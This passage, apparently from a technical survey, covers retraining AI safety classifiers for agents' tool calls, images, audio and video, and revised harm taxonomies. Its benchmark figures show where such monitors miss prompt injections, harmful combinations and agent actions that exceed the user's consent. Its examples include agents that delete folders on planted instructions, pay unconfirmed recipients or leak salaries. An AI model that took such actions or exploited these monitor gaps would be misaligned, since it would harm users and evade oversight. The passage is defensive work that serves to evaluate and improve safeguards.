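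| Classifier | OmniCompliance | TRIDENT finance | TRIDENT law | TRIDENT medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.785 → 0.875 | 0.512 → 0.874 | 0.567 → 0.781 | 0.599 → 0.967 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.885 → 0.908 | 0.776 → 0.854 | 0.674 → 0.774 | 0.821 → 0.946 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.689 → 0.749 | 0.807 → 0.837 | 0.741 → 0.778 | 0.903 → 0.896 |
| HarmBench | 0.720 → 0.735 | 0.801 → 0.812 | 0.808 → 0.808 | 0.890 → 0.894 |

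Sadhu and colleagues report an average gain of 0.32 for WildGuard. That average is close to the gains on the three TRIDENT sets, but the gain on OmniCompliance was only 0.09. WildGuard did little better than chance on TRIDENT in the request slot. A mismatch between the template and the text can even reverse the ranking. When WildGuard ran on two sets of model responses with a template for judging requests, its AUROCs were 0.33 and 0.26, well below chance.

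The effect on an agent's records could be larger or smaller than on regulatory cases, but pasting tool calls into a chat template still needs testing. The operator can format the same labelled records in several ways, for instance with the call in either slot of the template and with or without the tools' results, and compare the error rates. This requires no training, so it is worth doing before concluding that the classifier must be retrained.

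### One call or the whole trajectory

A classifier can judge each call before the program executes it, or judge the trajectory afterwards. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory about a classifier of the same name, counts a trajectory as unsafe if at least one of its steps is:

y = unsafe if and only if Unsafe(t_i) is true for some step i.

Chat classifiers have mostly learned to judge the last message in a conversation. The last message is a poor guide to what an agent has done, since the agent may leak a file in its third step and end with a polite note that the task is finished.

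A classifier that judges the whole trajectory has the most evidence, including what each call did, but by then any harm is done. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which presents the next version of the classifier, runs it just before the agent delivers its final response. This can block a harmful response but can't undo earlier actions, such as deleting a folder. For actions that are hard to undo, the classifier has to decide before execution, without seeing the result. A good score on completed trajectories doesn't show that it can do this. *ATBench* (2026), for example, gives each record a single verdict and does not label individual steps. *StepGuard* (2026) trained a classifier on both whole trajectories and records that stop at a proposed call.

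A single tool call may not give a classifier enough information to judge it. If an agent writes a script and runs it three steps later, the command that runs it may contain only the script's name. Anthropic tells its classifier to evaluate the script's contents in such cases, and to treat several commands chained together as one action.

The company measured this classifier's errors before execution and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite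 the project's history.

As with windows in a long reasoning trace, false alarms add up over a task. If 100 harmless calls reach the classifier and its errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% gives a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. How much this matters depends on what a block does. In Anthropic's system, the agent learns why the classifier refused the call and can try another way, and a person steps in after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company has since made this arrangement the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

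Mou and colleagues compared stopping the agent with giving it feedback. LlamaFirewall, a 2025 protection system for agents, ends the task when it detects an attack. With their own classifier, TS-Guard, inside LlamaFirewall, a GPT-4o agent under attack completed 20.8% of its legitimate tasks, and 1.0% of attacks succeeded. When TS-Guard instead returned its analysis to the agent, the agent completed 42.8% of the tasks, and 1.2% of attacks succeeded. An operator whose old classifier blocks too many tasks should therefore look at what happens after a flag as well as at the threshold.

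### Labels for actions

Chat classifiers' labels mostly describe content, such as hate speech or instructions for violence. Llama Guard's categories also include abuse of code interpreters, but that covers few of the things an agent can do wrong. In one example from *AgentDoG*, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The agent finds three contacts with that name and sends the money to one of them, a colleague, without asking which one the user meant. The agent lacks clear permission for this transfer, even though no attacker is involved and none of the text is offensive.

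The paper gives each unsafe trajectory three labels: where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm followed. The folder and the payment might get these labels, along with an agent that posts salaries in a public channel:

| Case | Source of the risk | What the agent did wrong | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a folder because a report says to | Instruction planted in a document | Acted without the user's consent | Damage to a system |
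| Pays one of three people with the same name | The agent's own reasoning | Acted without confirming | Financial loss |
| Posts salaries in a public channel | The agent's own reasoning | Disclosed private information | Loss of privacy |

If labellers had a single list of categories, they would have to choose between "planted instruction" and "data leakage" when a planted instruction causes a leak. Separate labels for the source, the kind of mistake and the harm avoid that conflict, but they are hard to assign. A version of AgentDoG trained to assign these labels identified the right source for 82.0% of unsafe trajectories, but the right kind of mistake, of 14 possible kinds, for only 32.4%. An operator can use the detailed labels to find gaps in the training data, but should not make blocking depend on them.

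Old labels for harmless text need checking too. If an agent reads a planted instruction and ignores it, the trajectory is safe, but a classifier trained to flag malicious text will still flag it because the record contains the attack.

### Chat classifiers on agents' records

R-Judge, a 2024 benchmark, was an early test of whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in agents' records, or trajectories. Its trajectories average 5.28 turns and use 114 tools in total. The first version of ATBench has 500 trajectories, half of them unsafe, which average 8.97 turns and use 1,575 tools in total. *AgentDoG* compares classifiers on both benchmarks and on a third, ASSE-Safety. The last two columns below give the shares of ATBench's unsafe and safe trajectories that each classifier flagged. The share for safe trajectories is calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

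| Classifier | Trained for | R-Judge F1 | ASSE-Safety F1 | ATBench F1 | Unsafe flagged | Safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Chat | 56.7 | 37.4 | 12.7 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Chat | 63.2 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 16.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | Chat | 9.0 | 25.1 | 19.5 | 10.8% | 0% |
| ShieldAgent | Agents | 84.6 | 82.9 | 70.9 | 58.4% | 6% |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agents | 92.7 | 81.2 | 93.0 | 95.6% | 10% |
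| Qwen3 4B | General use | 67.6 | 48.1 | 57.9 | 52.8% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 91.8 | 78.2 | 90.7 | 97.6% | 18% |

The chat classifiers in the table missed most of the unsafe trajectories. Another chat classifier caught 87.6% of them but also flagged 40% of the safe ones. The comparison between Qwen3 4B and AgentDoG 4B is the most useful for an operator, because AgentDoG is the same model after training on agents' records. This training nearly doubled the share of unsafe trajectories it caught and cut its false alarms by two thirds.

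The winners, AgentDoG and GPT-5.2, both had an advantage on ATBench. AgentDoG's developers generated its training data and ATBench by the same method, and GPT-5.2 was one of four models that helped label ATBench.

The chat classifiers' lack of false alarms suggests that a lower threshold would catch more, but we can't tell how much more from F1 scores. Sadhu and colleagues found that a new threshold raised WildGuard's F1 on regulatory cases from 12 to about 70. But half of those cases were violations, so a classifier that flagged every case would have scored 67.

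Mou and colleagues tested classifiers on single calls before execution. They used 731 steps from AgentHarm, where users make harmful requests, and 5,237 from ASB and 1,220 from AgentDojo, which contain prompt injections. These are the F1 scores, counting borderline calls as unsafe:

| Classifier | Trained for | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Chat | 86.4 | 24.8 | 33.3 |
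| Qwen3Guard | Chat | 86.3 | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| ShieldAgent | Agents | 82.6 | 54.4 | 58.9 |
| Safiron | Agents | 45.9 | 39.8 | 52.8 |
| TS-Guard | Agents | 90.2 | 94.8 | 86.2 |

The chat classifiers could still recognise a harmful request, which looks much the same whether the user wants an answer or an action. Their scores on AgentHarm are less impressive than they look, since 72% of its steps are unsafe and a classifier that flagged every step would score 84. The classifiers failed when the user's request was harmless and the attack came from elsewhere. For example, Qwen3Guard caught under 2% of the unsafe calls in AgentDojo.

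Classifiers trained for agents did not always perform well either. ShieldAgent caught 97% of the unsafe calls in AgentDojo but, judging by its accuracy, also flagged about 54% of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues found that an injection anywhere in the record was enough to make several classifiers flag harmless calls. TS-Guard flagged only about 7% of the safe calls in AgentDojo. Its training rewarded separate answers about whether the request was harmful, whether the proposed call was connected to an attack, and whether the call was safe. This led to fewer false alarms than rewarding only the answer about whether the call was safe.

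### New tools and new agents

There is fairly good evidence that a classifier retrained for one agent still works when the tools change. AgentDoG judged 92.8% of ATBench's trajectories correctly, although none of ATBench's tools appeared in its training data. The same method generated both ATBench and the training data, so this result shows transfer to new tools but not to new kinds of record. On two benchmarks that other groups built, AgentDoG's accuracy was 91.8% and 80.4%.

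*AgentDoG 1.5* reports that the original classifier's accuracy fell to 64.0% on a newer version of ATBench with 1,000 trajectories. It still caught 88.9% of unsafe trajectories, but the reported figures imply that it flagged about 61% of the safe ones, up from 10%. GPT-5.2 also dropped, from 90.0% to 69.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 76%. Part of the classifier's drop may therefore come from the newer records being harder for some models, rather than from a failure to transfer. Because most of the new errors were false alarms, an operator in this situation should try a higher threshold first.

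The updated classifier, AgentDoG 1.5, scored 72.4% on the newer benchmark. Its 4-billion-parameter version also scored 80.0% on records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 84.0% on records from OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. The developers had first trained it on each agent's record format, so these scores show that adaptation works but don't measure transfer without it. Covering the new agents also required new labels for risks such as bypassing an approval step or obeying instructions hidden in a code repository.

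Changing only the model behind the agent is closest to what most operators do. Mou and colleagues ran the same classifiers with agents based on two different models. The agents received feedback from the classifier whenever it flagged a call. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded when ASB planted instructions in the tools' results:

| Classifier | GPT-4o agent | Qwen2.5 14B agent |
|---|---|---|
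| None | 80.0% | 86.5% |
| Safiron | 65.5% | 69.8% |
| ShieldAgent | 16.3% | 38.3% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 7.0% |

TS-Guard protected the GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 agents about equally well, although its training and test sets were built from records of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Qwen3 model, not Qwen2.5. Some of its training data came from ASB, but the pattern was similar on AgentDojo, which supplied none. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time against the GPT-4o agent and 1.8% against the Qwen2.5 agent. With ShieldAgent, the attack success rate on ASB more than doubled when the agent changed. The classifier may have missed more of the Qwen2.5 agent's harmful calls, or that agent may have ignored more of the feedback. An operator can't tell which from the success rates alone, and should also record which calls the classifier flagged.

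Changing the model can also change how common harmful calls are. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 56% of the time against the unprotected GPT-4o agent and 18% of the time against the unprotected Qwen2.5 agent. In *LEANGUARD*'s tests of unprotected agents on customer-service tasks, an automated judge found policy violations in 14% to 15% of episodes with the two smallest models and in 5% to 8% with the three larger ones.

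If the old classifier needs retraining, it may not need much data. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,000 labelled cases from chat datasets as longer conversations, agents' records and records of several agents working together. They trained the smallest version of Qwen3Guard on all the forms at once, with a loss that pushes the classifier to represent different forms of the same case similarly. Its F1 rose by 56.6 points on ATBench and fell by an average of 0.35 points on chat benchmarks. An operator may therefore be able to add agents' records to the training data without making the classifier much worse at chat.

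Rewriting chat cases teaches the classifier to recognise a familiar harm in a new format, but a harm that arises only from an action, such as deleting the right folder at the wrong time, may have no chat version to rewrite. For these harms, the training data should include pairs like the two deletions, with the same call but different histories, so that the classifier can't succeed by memorising dangerous commands. Pham and colleagues also found that every public classifier they tested had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format, so the old threshold should be checked on the new records before it is reused.

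Testing a classifier on a successor agent is harder than replaying chat requests. Once the successor makes a different tool call from its predecessor, it gets a different result, and their trajectories diverge. The operator needs a test environment with simulated tools that starts both agents from the same files, permissions and instructions and lets each finish its task. People can then label each agent's calls, and the operator can compare the unchanged classifier's error rates on the two agents.

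## Images, audio and video

A successor model may accept or produce pictures, speech or video that the old classifier can't read, so harmful requests and answers can go unchecked. Even a classifier that reads every medium can miss harm that arises only from a combination of them. *OmniGuard* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture of someone standing on a rooftop, sent with the words "I want to fly". Each part is harmless alone, but together they suggest suicide.

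### Why a text classifier needs a new component

A text classifier splits its input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has no entries for pixels or sound waves. A new threshold or more training on text can't change this. To read another medium, a language model needs an encoder, which turns the picture or recording into numbers, and usually a projector, a small network that converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for tokens. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation model at TikTok that combines an audio encoder, a projector and a language model. The new parts need training too, so the operator has to replace the old classifier or run another one beside it.

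The old classifier can still check text. If the new model accepts pictures but answers in writing, a response classifier can check every answer, but it may lack the context to judge it. For example, "Yes, use equal parts" is good advice for a salad dressing but dangerous for two cleaning products, and only the user's photograph shows which the user is asking about.

If the successor produces pictures, the safeguards must check those pictures as well as the requests. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a benchmark for models that both read and produce images, includes tasks in which a user supplies a harmless picture and asks the model to edit it into a harmful one. Speech is sometimes easier to check because the system writes its answer as text before speaking it. The old response classifier can check that text, but it can't detect whether the voice imitates a real person.

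A classifier that reads the guarded model's activations may need new training to judge requests with pictures, even though pictures affect those activations. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) tested such classifiers, trained only on text, on requests with pictures. The classifiers labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests safe.

### Captions and transcripts

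The cheapest repair is to turn everything into text. A captioning model describes each picture or video, speech-recognition software transcribes each recording, and the old classifier reads the result. This needs no new training data, and human reviewers can read the captions too. But some information is lost:

| Medium | What the text usually keeps | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | The words | Tone, the speaker's age and identity, background sounds |
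| Picture | The main objects, and writing if the software reads it | Small details, layout |
| Video | Events the captioner noticed | Brief events, the order of actions, sound |

Ye and colleagues measured the loss for audio. They gave a moderation model either a transcript or the recording itself, with the same accompanying information about each video. The test sets contained about 45,500 items for sexual content, 12% of them violations, and 117,403 for violence, 8% of them violations. These are the AUPRCs; random guessing would score about 0.12 and 0.08:

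| Input | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.447 | 0.559 |
| Recording, main model frozen | 0.488 | 0.562 |
| Recording, whole model trained | 0.554 | 0.580 |

For violence, the transcript was nearly as good as the recording, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. For sexual content the gap is 0.107, but replacing the transcript with the recording accounted for only 0.041 of it, and training the whole model accounted for the rest. Ye and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't separate the value of sound from the effects of transcription errors or better adaptation to the policy.

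They also found that a model can get better at transcription and worse at moderation. With the same training budget, a model trained on data that emphasised transcription had an error rate of 20.3% on a multilingual speech test, compared with 29.9% for a model trained on more reasoning about audio. But the second model was better at moderation, scoring 0.565 against 0.459 for sexual content and 0.580 against 0.517 for violence. An operator therefore shouldn't choose an audio classifier by its word error rate. A text classifier might still benefit from better transcripts, since both models in this comparison processed the recordings directly.

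The evidence on captions is weaker. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) ran text classifiers on neutral captions from three captioning models. One classifier was right about 66% of the time whichever model wrote the captions. In another configuration, it caught about 96% of unsafe items but flagged so many safe ones that its accuracy was 50% to 52%. The classifiers were not run on the original pictures, so it is unclear how much of the error came from captioning.

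A captioner trained on the operator's policy may do better because it learns which details matter. *UNIVID* (2026) reports that a moderation system built around such a captioner reduced missed violations by 42.7% and wrongful blocks by 37.0%, in relative terms. These are the developers' figures. The system also used the captioner's internal representations and specially trained versions of it, so captions alone may not explain the gain.

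Before training anything, an operator can test whether captions or transcripts are good enough for a text classifier. One group of people labels a sample of the original pictures or recordings, and another group labels the same sample using only the captions or transcripts. If the second group often gets the label wrong, the text has lost the necessary information, and retraining a text classifier on it won't help. If the second group gets the label right but the old classifier doesn't, retraining on the text may work.

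### Adding a detector for sound

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) combines a text classifier for the transcript with a small audio classifier, SoundGuard, which detects cues the words don't capture, such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice, gunfire or screams. The text classifier was trained on text that had been converted to speech and transcribed back, so that it would handle transcription errors. An operator could process old labelled data the same way.

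Written rules combine the two sets of scores. A rule r applies if

s_k ≥ τ_k for every sound cue k in the rule, and c_l ≥ τ_l for every content risk l in the rule,

where s and c are the scores and τ the thresholds. One rule might require both a child's voice and sexual content. The operator can change the rules without retraining either classifier.

On the paper's own speech test, AudioGuard correctly identified both the sound cue and the content risk in 83.2% of cases, compared with 35.7% for Gemini 3 and 28.9% for GPT-Audio, two general models prompted to act as classifiers. That comparison exaggerates the weakness of transcripts, because the developers kept only unsafe recordings that ordinary transcript moderation had missed. On four existing benchmarks, one of them also by Kang and co-workers, AudioGuard beat the best general model by only 1 to 6 percentage points. Some of the figures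 are inconsistent. On one test set, the paper reports 89.0% accuracy on both labels together but 79.0% on the sound label alone, which is impossible if both figures cover the same recordings.

### Harm that neither part contains

Running one classifier on the words and another on the picture catches a request if either part is harmful. It can't reliably catch a harmful combination of harmless parts. Consider two pictures and two messages:

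| | "I want to fly" | "How do I mix these?" |
|---|---|---|
| Person on a rooftop | Harmful | Harmless |
| Bottles of bleach and ammonia | Harmless | Harmful |

Suppose each picture and each message gets a single harm score, and a higher score never makes a flag less likely. If the rooftop picture scores at least as high as the bottles picture, any threshold that flags the bottles with "How do I mix these?" also flags the rooftop with the same words, a harmless combination. If the bottles picture scores higher, any threshold that flags the rooftop with "I want to fly" also flags the bottles with those words, which is harmless too. Retraining the two classifiers separately can't solve this. AudioGuard's rules avoid the problem for combinations that somebody anticipated, because they use named cues instead of a single score. Other combinations need one classifier that processes both parts together.

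Even then, the training labels have to reflect the combination. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from the French company Mistral whose training labels count a picture with text as unsafe if either part is unsafe. Under that rule, the rooftop example would be labelled safe. *KidsNanny* (2026) notes that the developers of Google's ShieldGemma 2 explicitly excluded harm that arises from a combination of media, such as a harmless picture given a harmful meaning by the words printed on it.

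Independent results suggest that current classifiers help little here. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several classifiers with the same vision-language model on SIUO, a set of 167 cases in which the picture and text are each harmless on their own. Without a classifier, the model gave an answer that was both safe and useful in 47.3% of cases. The figure fell to between 18.6% and 43.7% when a classifier checked the request, and reached at most 47.9%, a gain of one case, when a classifier checked the answer. Part of the problem is the score, since a system that correctly blocks a request with a fixed refusal may not get credit for being useful, so the results don't show how many harmful combinations each classifier missed.

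The researchers also built a more direct test from groups that combine two pictures with two requests. In one group, the pictures show different parts of a lifting sling, one of them visibly frayed, and the user wants either to lift something with it or to use it in a lesson without a load. Only the frayed part combined with the request to lift is risky. In 60 groups where the effect of the request depended on the picture, their classifier, JudiAct, judged all four combinations correctly in 19. Two general Qwen models, including the one JudiAct was trained from, did so in none. Training on such cases clearly helped, but JudiAct still made at least one mistake in about two thirds of the groups.

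An operator who retrains a classifier for combined harm needs matched examples in which one part stays the same and the label changes. As with the two folder deletions in the previous section, the classifier then can't succeed by memorising a suspicious picture or phrase. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) describes such a dataset, SSU-Bench.

### When an image classifier goes out of date

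An image classifier can also fail when the medium stays the same but the pictures change. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, compared classifiers on about 10,000 pictures, half from the web and half from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. These are the F1 scores for sexual content:

| Classifier | Training pictures | Real-world pictures | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
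| SD_Filter | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | Real-world | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real-world | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | AI-generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |

The two classifiers trained on real-world pictures did worse on generated ones, while the classifier trained on generated pictures did better on them. This fits the idea that classifiers work best on pictures like those they were trained on, although the two sets of pictures also differed in what they showed. Q16, another classifier trained on real-world pictures, scored lower on generated pictures than on real ones for violence (0.612 versus 0.693) but much higher for shocking content (0.836 versus 0.630).

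Qu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test. They took 17 real-world pictures that the classifiers had correctly recognised as unsafe, redrew each as an oil painting at six strengths, and repeated each original in grids of 4, 9 and 16 copies. People removed any versions whose content had changed. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the painting style got stronger and the grids got larger. The sample is small, but this is better evidence that style and layout alone can hide unsafe content. The researchers responded by adding generated pictures to the training data.

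The gallery's pictures came from models such as Stable Diffusion, and today's generators are far more realistic. This realism may have narrowed the gap for classifiers trained on photographs, or newer pictures may differ in other ways. A similar comparison for the generators of 2025 and 2026 is hard to find. Calvi and colleagues, for instance, use UnsafeBench but report only one score for the whole set. An operator who changes the image generator should run the replay test on pictures from both the old and new generators.

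### Guards that read pictures

Developers usually build a multimodal guard by fine-tuning a model that already has the right encoders. Their products cover different media:

| Guard | Parameters | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 11 billion | Text and pictures |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Text and pictures |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 4 billion | Pictures |
| ResponseGuard | 2 billion | Text and pictures |
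| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Text and pictures |
| OmniGuard | 3 or 7 billion | Text, pictures, video and audio |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 3 or 7 billion | Text, pictures, video and audio |

ShieldGemma 2 covers only sexually explicit, violent and dangerous content. Shieldstral has no fixed list of harms. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture is safe to show to a minor, and can change it without retraining the classifier.

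The main constraint on training is a shortage of labelled pictures. Only 4.5 million of Shieldstral's 54.1 million training samples include pictures. A language model can write large amounts of unsafe text, but Calvi and colleagues could not generate unsafe pictures in the same way. They added ordinary pictures as harmless examples and used a language model to write roughly 2,000 different questions to ask about the pictures. They report that Shieldstral averaged an F1 score of 83.8 on three image benchmarks, compared with 77.6 for OmniGuard.

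He and colleagues provide an outside comparison, because they tested other developers' guards alongside their own. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Guard | BeaverTails-V answers | SPA-VL requests | SPA-VL answers | Text requests | Text answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 49.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 73.7 | 67.2 |
| Shieldstral | 76.5 | 68.1 | 66.8 | 88.8 | 79.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL Eco 3B | 64.4 | 84.3 | 72.4 | 88.8 | 78.8 |
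| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 60.3 | 62.2 | 59.8 | 87.8 | 75.8 |
| SafeAtlas 8B | 79.1 | 81.1 | 75.2 | – | – |

The first three columns involve pictures, and every guard scored on both pictures and text did worse on pictures. Among the guards that handle both, Shieldstral had the highest average, slightly above JudiAct, which makes the comparison more credible. SafeAtlas did well on all three image tests. According to *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), SafeAtlas's training includes separate judgements of the picture, the request and the answer.

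The weakness on pictures also shows up in a complete system. When Llama Guard 4 checked a model's answers, the share of text attacks that failed on HarmBench rose from 85.9% to 95.6%. On MM-SafetyBench, whose attacks include pictures, the share of failed attacks rose only from 59.2% to 61.7%. A guard that accepts pictures as input may still give little protection against picture attacks.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, which gives a score without writing out its reasoning. It takes about 68 milliseconds per verdict, compared with 10 seconds for a guard that reasons first, so it can check an answer after every sentence. At one threshold, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they were finished, but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

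ResponseGuard's average precision fell from 81.7% on text benchmarks to 67.7% on image benchmarks, while recall fell less, from 87.1% to 81.9%. Na suspects the cause is the image encoder, which was frozen during training, but did not test this by training the encoder too. Harmful examples may also have been rarer in the image benchmarks, which would by itself lower precision. An operator can check by measuring the false-positive rate on harmless images, and may need a separate threshold for requests that contain images.

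In the same paper, Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 score of 0.48 out of 100 on a set of harmful pictures, which means it caught almost none of them. The test was a little unfair because the guard was designed to judge conversations and these pictures came without one. But an operator whose successor model generates pictures needs a guard that can judge a picture alone.

### Guards for video and audio

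Many guards treat a video as a series of separate pictures. Zhu, Liu and colleagues argue in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) that this misses harm that depends on the order of events, such as a step-by-step demonstration of assembling a weapon. They trained their guard on 181,000 samples of text, pictures, video and audio, with explanations written by larger models. OmniGuard used a similar method with 210,000 samples.

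On UCF-Crime, a set of surveillance videos, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 8.2 and the larger GuardReasoner-Omni had 89.9. Much of that gap may be because GuardReasoner-Omni was trained partly on videos from UCF-Crime, whereas Llama Guard 4 was built to judge conversations rather than identify crimes in footage. On VA-SafetyBench, which pairs videos with text requests, the scores were much closer, with 77.0 for Llama Guard 4 and 91.4 for GuardReasoner-Omni.

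GuardReasoner-Omni's audio scores range from nearly 100 on two sets of harmful spoken requests to 45.4 on MuTox, a collection of toxic speech. The high scores mean little, because a general Qwen model with no safety-classifier training also scored nearly 100 on both sets. Synthetic speech is also a poor test because, as Kang and colleagues point out, having a machine read written prompts aloud doesn't add the risks specific to sound. An operator should test an audio guard on real recordings that include background noise and people of different ages.

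The results from He and colleagues are another reason for caution about GuardReasoner-Omni. Its developers report an average F1 score of 92.4 for requests on five image benchmarks, including SPA-VL, but it scored only 62.2 on SPA-VL requests in the outside test. It was also the strictest guard in that test. When it checked requests, the system's average score for handling harmful requests rose from 76.5 to 92.7, but the system's score on tests of useful help and context fell from 67.2 to 47.8. The operator should therefore include many harmless pictures and recordings in the test set, especially ones that look or sound alarming, such as news footage or a siren in a film.

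## Revised definitions of harm

The changes covered so far mostly don't affect the definition of harm. The successor's text or pictures may look unfamiliar, but people can still label them by the old policy. A revised harm taxonomy causes the concept shift described in the first section. The correct label for the same text changes, so some of the labels in the classifier's training data are now wrong.

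Suppose a user writes that they want to hurt themselves, and the model answers kindly and suggests calling a friend but doesn't link to a helpline. This answer is unsafe under the first Llama Guard policy (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*), as is any reply to such a message that lacks links to health resources, "even if entirely supportive". The same answer is safe under Llama Guard 2, released in 2024, which counts an answer as unsafe only if it enables, encourages or endorses self-harm. Other labels changed from safe to unsafe. An answer that tells a tenant how to fight an eviction fits none of the 2023 categories, but Llama Guard 2 has a category for specialised legal, medical and financial advice.

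Old test labels become wrong in the same way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test answers are harmful under the old policy, and the new policy reclassifies 20 of these as harmless and 50 others as harmful. A classifier that follows the new policy perfectly flags 130 answers, but only 80 of them are harmful under the old labels, so its F1 score on the old test is 0.70. An outdated classifier that follows the old policy perfectly scores 1.00. An operator who forgets to relabel the test set will therefore keep the outdated classifier.

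### Which old labels can stay

Some revisions require much more relabelling than others. The last column below shows how much each kind of revision would require for the 13,997 answers that Inan and colleagues' team labelled for the first Llama Guard.

| Change | Old harmful labels | Old harmless labels | Answers to reread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a category | Still harmful | Any may be wrong | 6,550 (all the safe ones) |
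| Split a category | Still harmful, but need a new category | Still correct | 4,292 (if it is criminal planning) |
| Merge categories | A program can rename them | Still correct | None |
| Narrow a category | May be wrong in that category | Still correct | 96 (if it is self-harm) |

A "safe" label means only that the answer fitted none of the categories on the list at the time. Once the list includes defamation, any of the 6,550 answers labelled safe might fall into that category. Widening an existing category has the same effect.

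Splitting or merging harm categories changes an answer's category but not whether it is harmful, provided the new categories cover exactly the same answers as the old ones. If the operator blocks all harmful answers alike, neither change requires retraining. If the operator treats categories differently, someone has to sort the answers in a split category into the new ones, and the classifier has to learn the distinction.

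Loosening a policy usually requires less labelling than tightening it, because most traffic is harmless. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmful answers among 100,000, narrowing a category means rereading at most 1,000 answers, while adding a category could mean rereading 99,000. Screening with a second classifier, as in the replay test, reduces the number to reread.

Revisions often combine these changes. The first Llama Guard had one category for guns and illegal weapons, including explosives and biological agents. Llama Guard 2 puts unlicensed firearms under non-violent crimes, along with theft and drug crimes, and has a separate category for weapons of mass destruction. The operator has to compare the definitions category by category, because categories with similar names can have different rules.

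### Llama Guard from 6 to 14 categories

Meta has revised the harm categories of its Llama Guard classifier several times. The first version covered violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, regulated substances, self-harm and criminal planning. Later versions follow a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks.

| Version | Categories | Change |
|---|---|---|
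| Llama Guard (2023) | 6 | – |
| Llama Guard 2 (2024) | 11 | Adopts 11 of the 13 MLCommons hazards |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (2024) | 14 | Adds defamation, elections and code-interpreter abuse |
| Llama Guard 3 1B and 11B Vision (2024) | 13 | Omit code-interpreter abuse |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | 14 | Same list as Llama Guard 3 8B |

The counts come from Inan and colleagues' paper and Meta's model cards, which are available as Hugging Face's *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF* and *Llama Guard 4 12B*, and Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, *Llama-Guard-3-1B* and *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*.

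For version 2, Meta kept the old training examples and relabelled them under the new taxonomy. It then tested both versions against labels based on that taxonomy. The old classifier had an F1 score of 0.665 and the new one 0.915. Meta attributes the gap to the growth from 6 to 11 categories. Changing the old classifier's threshold would probably have closed part of the gap, since that classifier wrongly flagged only 2.7% of harmless items and had an AUPRC of 0.854, compared with 0.974 for the new one.

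Llama Guard 2 missed 27.7% of harmful answers about self-harm, its worst result in any category, but only 5.7% of those that violated privacy, which was a new category. Self-harm had been the rarest category in the original data, with 96 answers. So a classifier can still perform poorly on a category kept from the earlier version, especially if the category's definition has changed and there are few examples to relabel.

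Llama Guard 3 has a category for code-interpreter abuse, which covers attempts to misuse a program that runs code, for example to break out of its isolated environment. On Meta's test for this category, Llama Guard 2, which lacked it, wrongly flagged 67.0% of harmless items, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 12.5%. AUPRC also rose from 0.677 to 0.967, so a new threshold for the old classifier could not have matched the retrained one. A classifier may mistake harmless code that deals with permissions or system commands for an attack if it was trained on few examples of either.

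Meta kept the same list of harm categories for Llama Guard 4, so it could reuse the training data from two versions of Llama Guard 3. It added examples with several images and more examples in other languages. On English answers, the new classifier caught 69% of the harmful ones, 4 percentage points more than its predecessor, and its false-positive rate fell by 3 points to 11%.

Even a small revision can break software that relies on the classifier's output. Llama Guard returns a code for each violated category, and some codes changed meaning between versions. S5 means specialised advice in Llama Guard 2 but defamation in Llama Guard 3. If a medical service had set its software to ignore S5, then after the upgrade it would let defamation through and block medical advice.

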